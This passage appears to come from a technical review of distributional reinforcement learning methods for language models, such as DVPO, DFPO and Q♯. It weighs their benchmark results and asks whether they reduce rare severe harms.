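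| PPO with an ordinary critic | 37.3% | 34.7% | 85.2% |
| PPO with a worst-case critic | 36.2% | 36.0% | – |
| DVPO | 39.6% | 39.7% | 86.8% |

DVPO did best in all three settings, but the evidence is modest. After training on mathematics, more than half of its gain over PPO came from AIME 2024, a contest with only 30 questions. The results also depend on tuning. When the parameter that controls the tails was 0, accuracy after training on science was 36.4%, below ordinary PPO, compared with 39.6% at 0.1 and 37.4% at 0.2. Zhu and colleagues compared these values on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, so some of the advantage may come from picking the best value.

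DVPO is also not risk-averse in the sense needed to prevent rare harm. To update the policy, it calculates an advantage for each quantile, which estimates how much better a token turned out than the critic predicted, and then averages these advantages with equal weight. Because every step is linear, the result equals an ordinary advantage calculated from the critic's mean prediction. The tail terms can make that prediction more or less accurate, but the policy still maximizes average reward. The lowest quantile is at the 0.5% level, so the critic would also miss a failure as rare as policy B's.

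The follow-up, *DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), replaces the separate quantiles with a network that gradually transforms random noise into samples of the future reward. It again outperformed PPO and other methods on dialogue, mathematics and science tasks with noisy rewards. Neither paper tested whether severely harmful outputs became rarer.

Q♯, the steering method described earlier, also predicts a distribution of rewards. Zhou and colleagues average the exponentials of these rewards. The exponential is one of the few functions that step-by-step methods handle exactly, so this avoids the problem with greedy CVaR. But Q♯ maximizes reward under a KL penalty and is not meant to avoid severe harm.

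### How far the results transfer

In the simulated tasks, some of the randomness comes from the environment. A trader faces random prices and a lander faces random wind, so even a perfect policy has a spread of outcomes. When a language model writes a single response, the only randomness is the policy's own sampling, so the spread in a critic's prediction shrinks as training concentrates the policy on fewer wordings. Conversations and agent tasks are closer to the simulations because they also involve randomness from outside the policy.

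The rewards also differ. A game's score and a trader's profit are what the experimenters want to improve, so a bad tail in the critic's prediction reflects bad outcomes. With a learned cost model, the critic predicts that model's scores, so even an accurate critic's tail includes harmless outputs that the cost model wrongly scores as harmful.

Neither distributional reinforcement learning nor language model research has enough repeated runs to rank similar methods with confidence. Lim and Malik used three training runs per setting, although simulations take little enough compute to repeat many times, which should make their results more reliable. RAD's comparison of risk measures on a language model also used three. On the lander, the earlier static method did badly in three of its five runs.

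The simulated experiments also used large alphas (10% and 25% in the two Atari tests, 20% or more on the lander), so they provide little evidence about harms that occur once in 10,000 responses. Dabney and colleagues point out that a distributional critic is meant to capture the randomness of outcomes, not uncertainty about its own predictions. If a severe failure never appeared in training, the critic may predict a narrow range of low costs, and a policy that relies on the tail of that predicted distribution would treat a dangerous conversation as safe.
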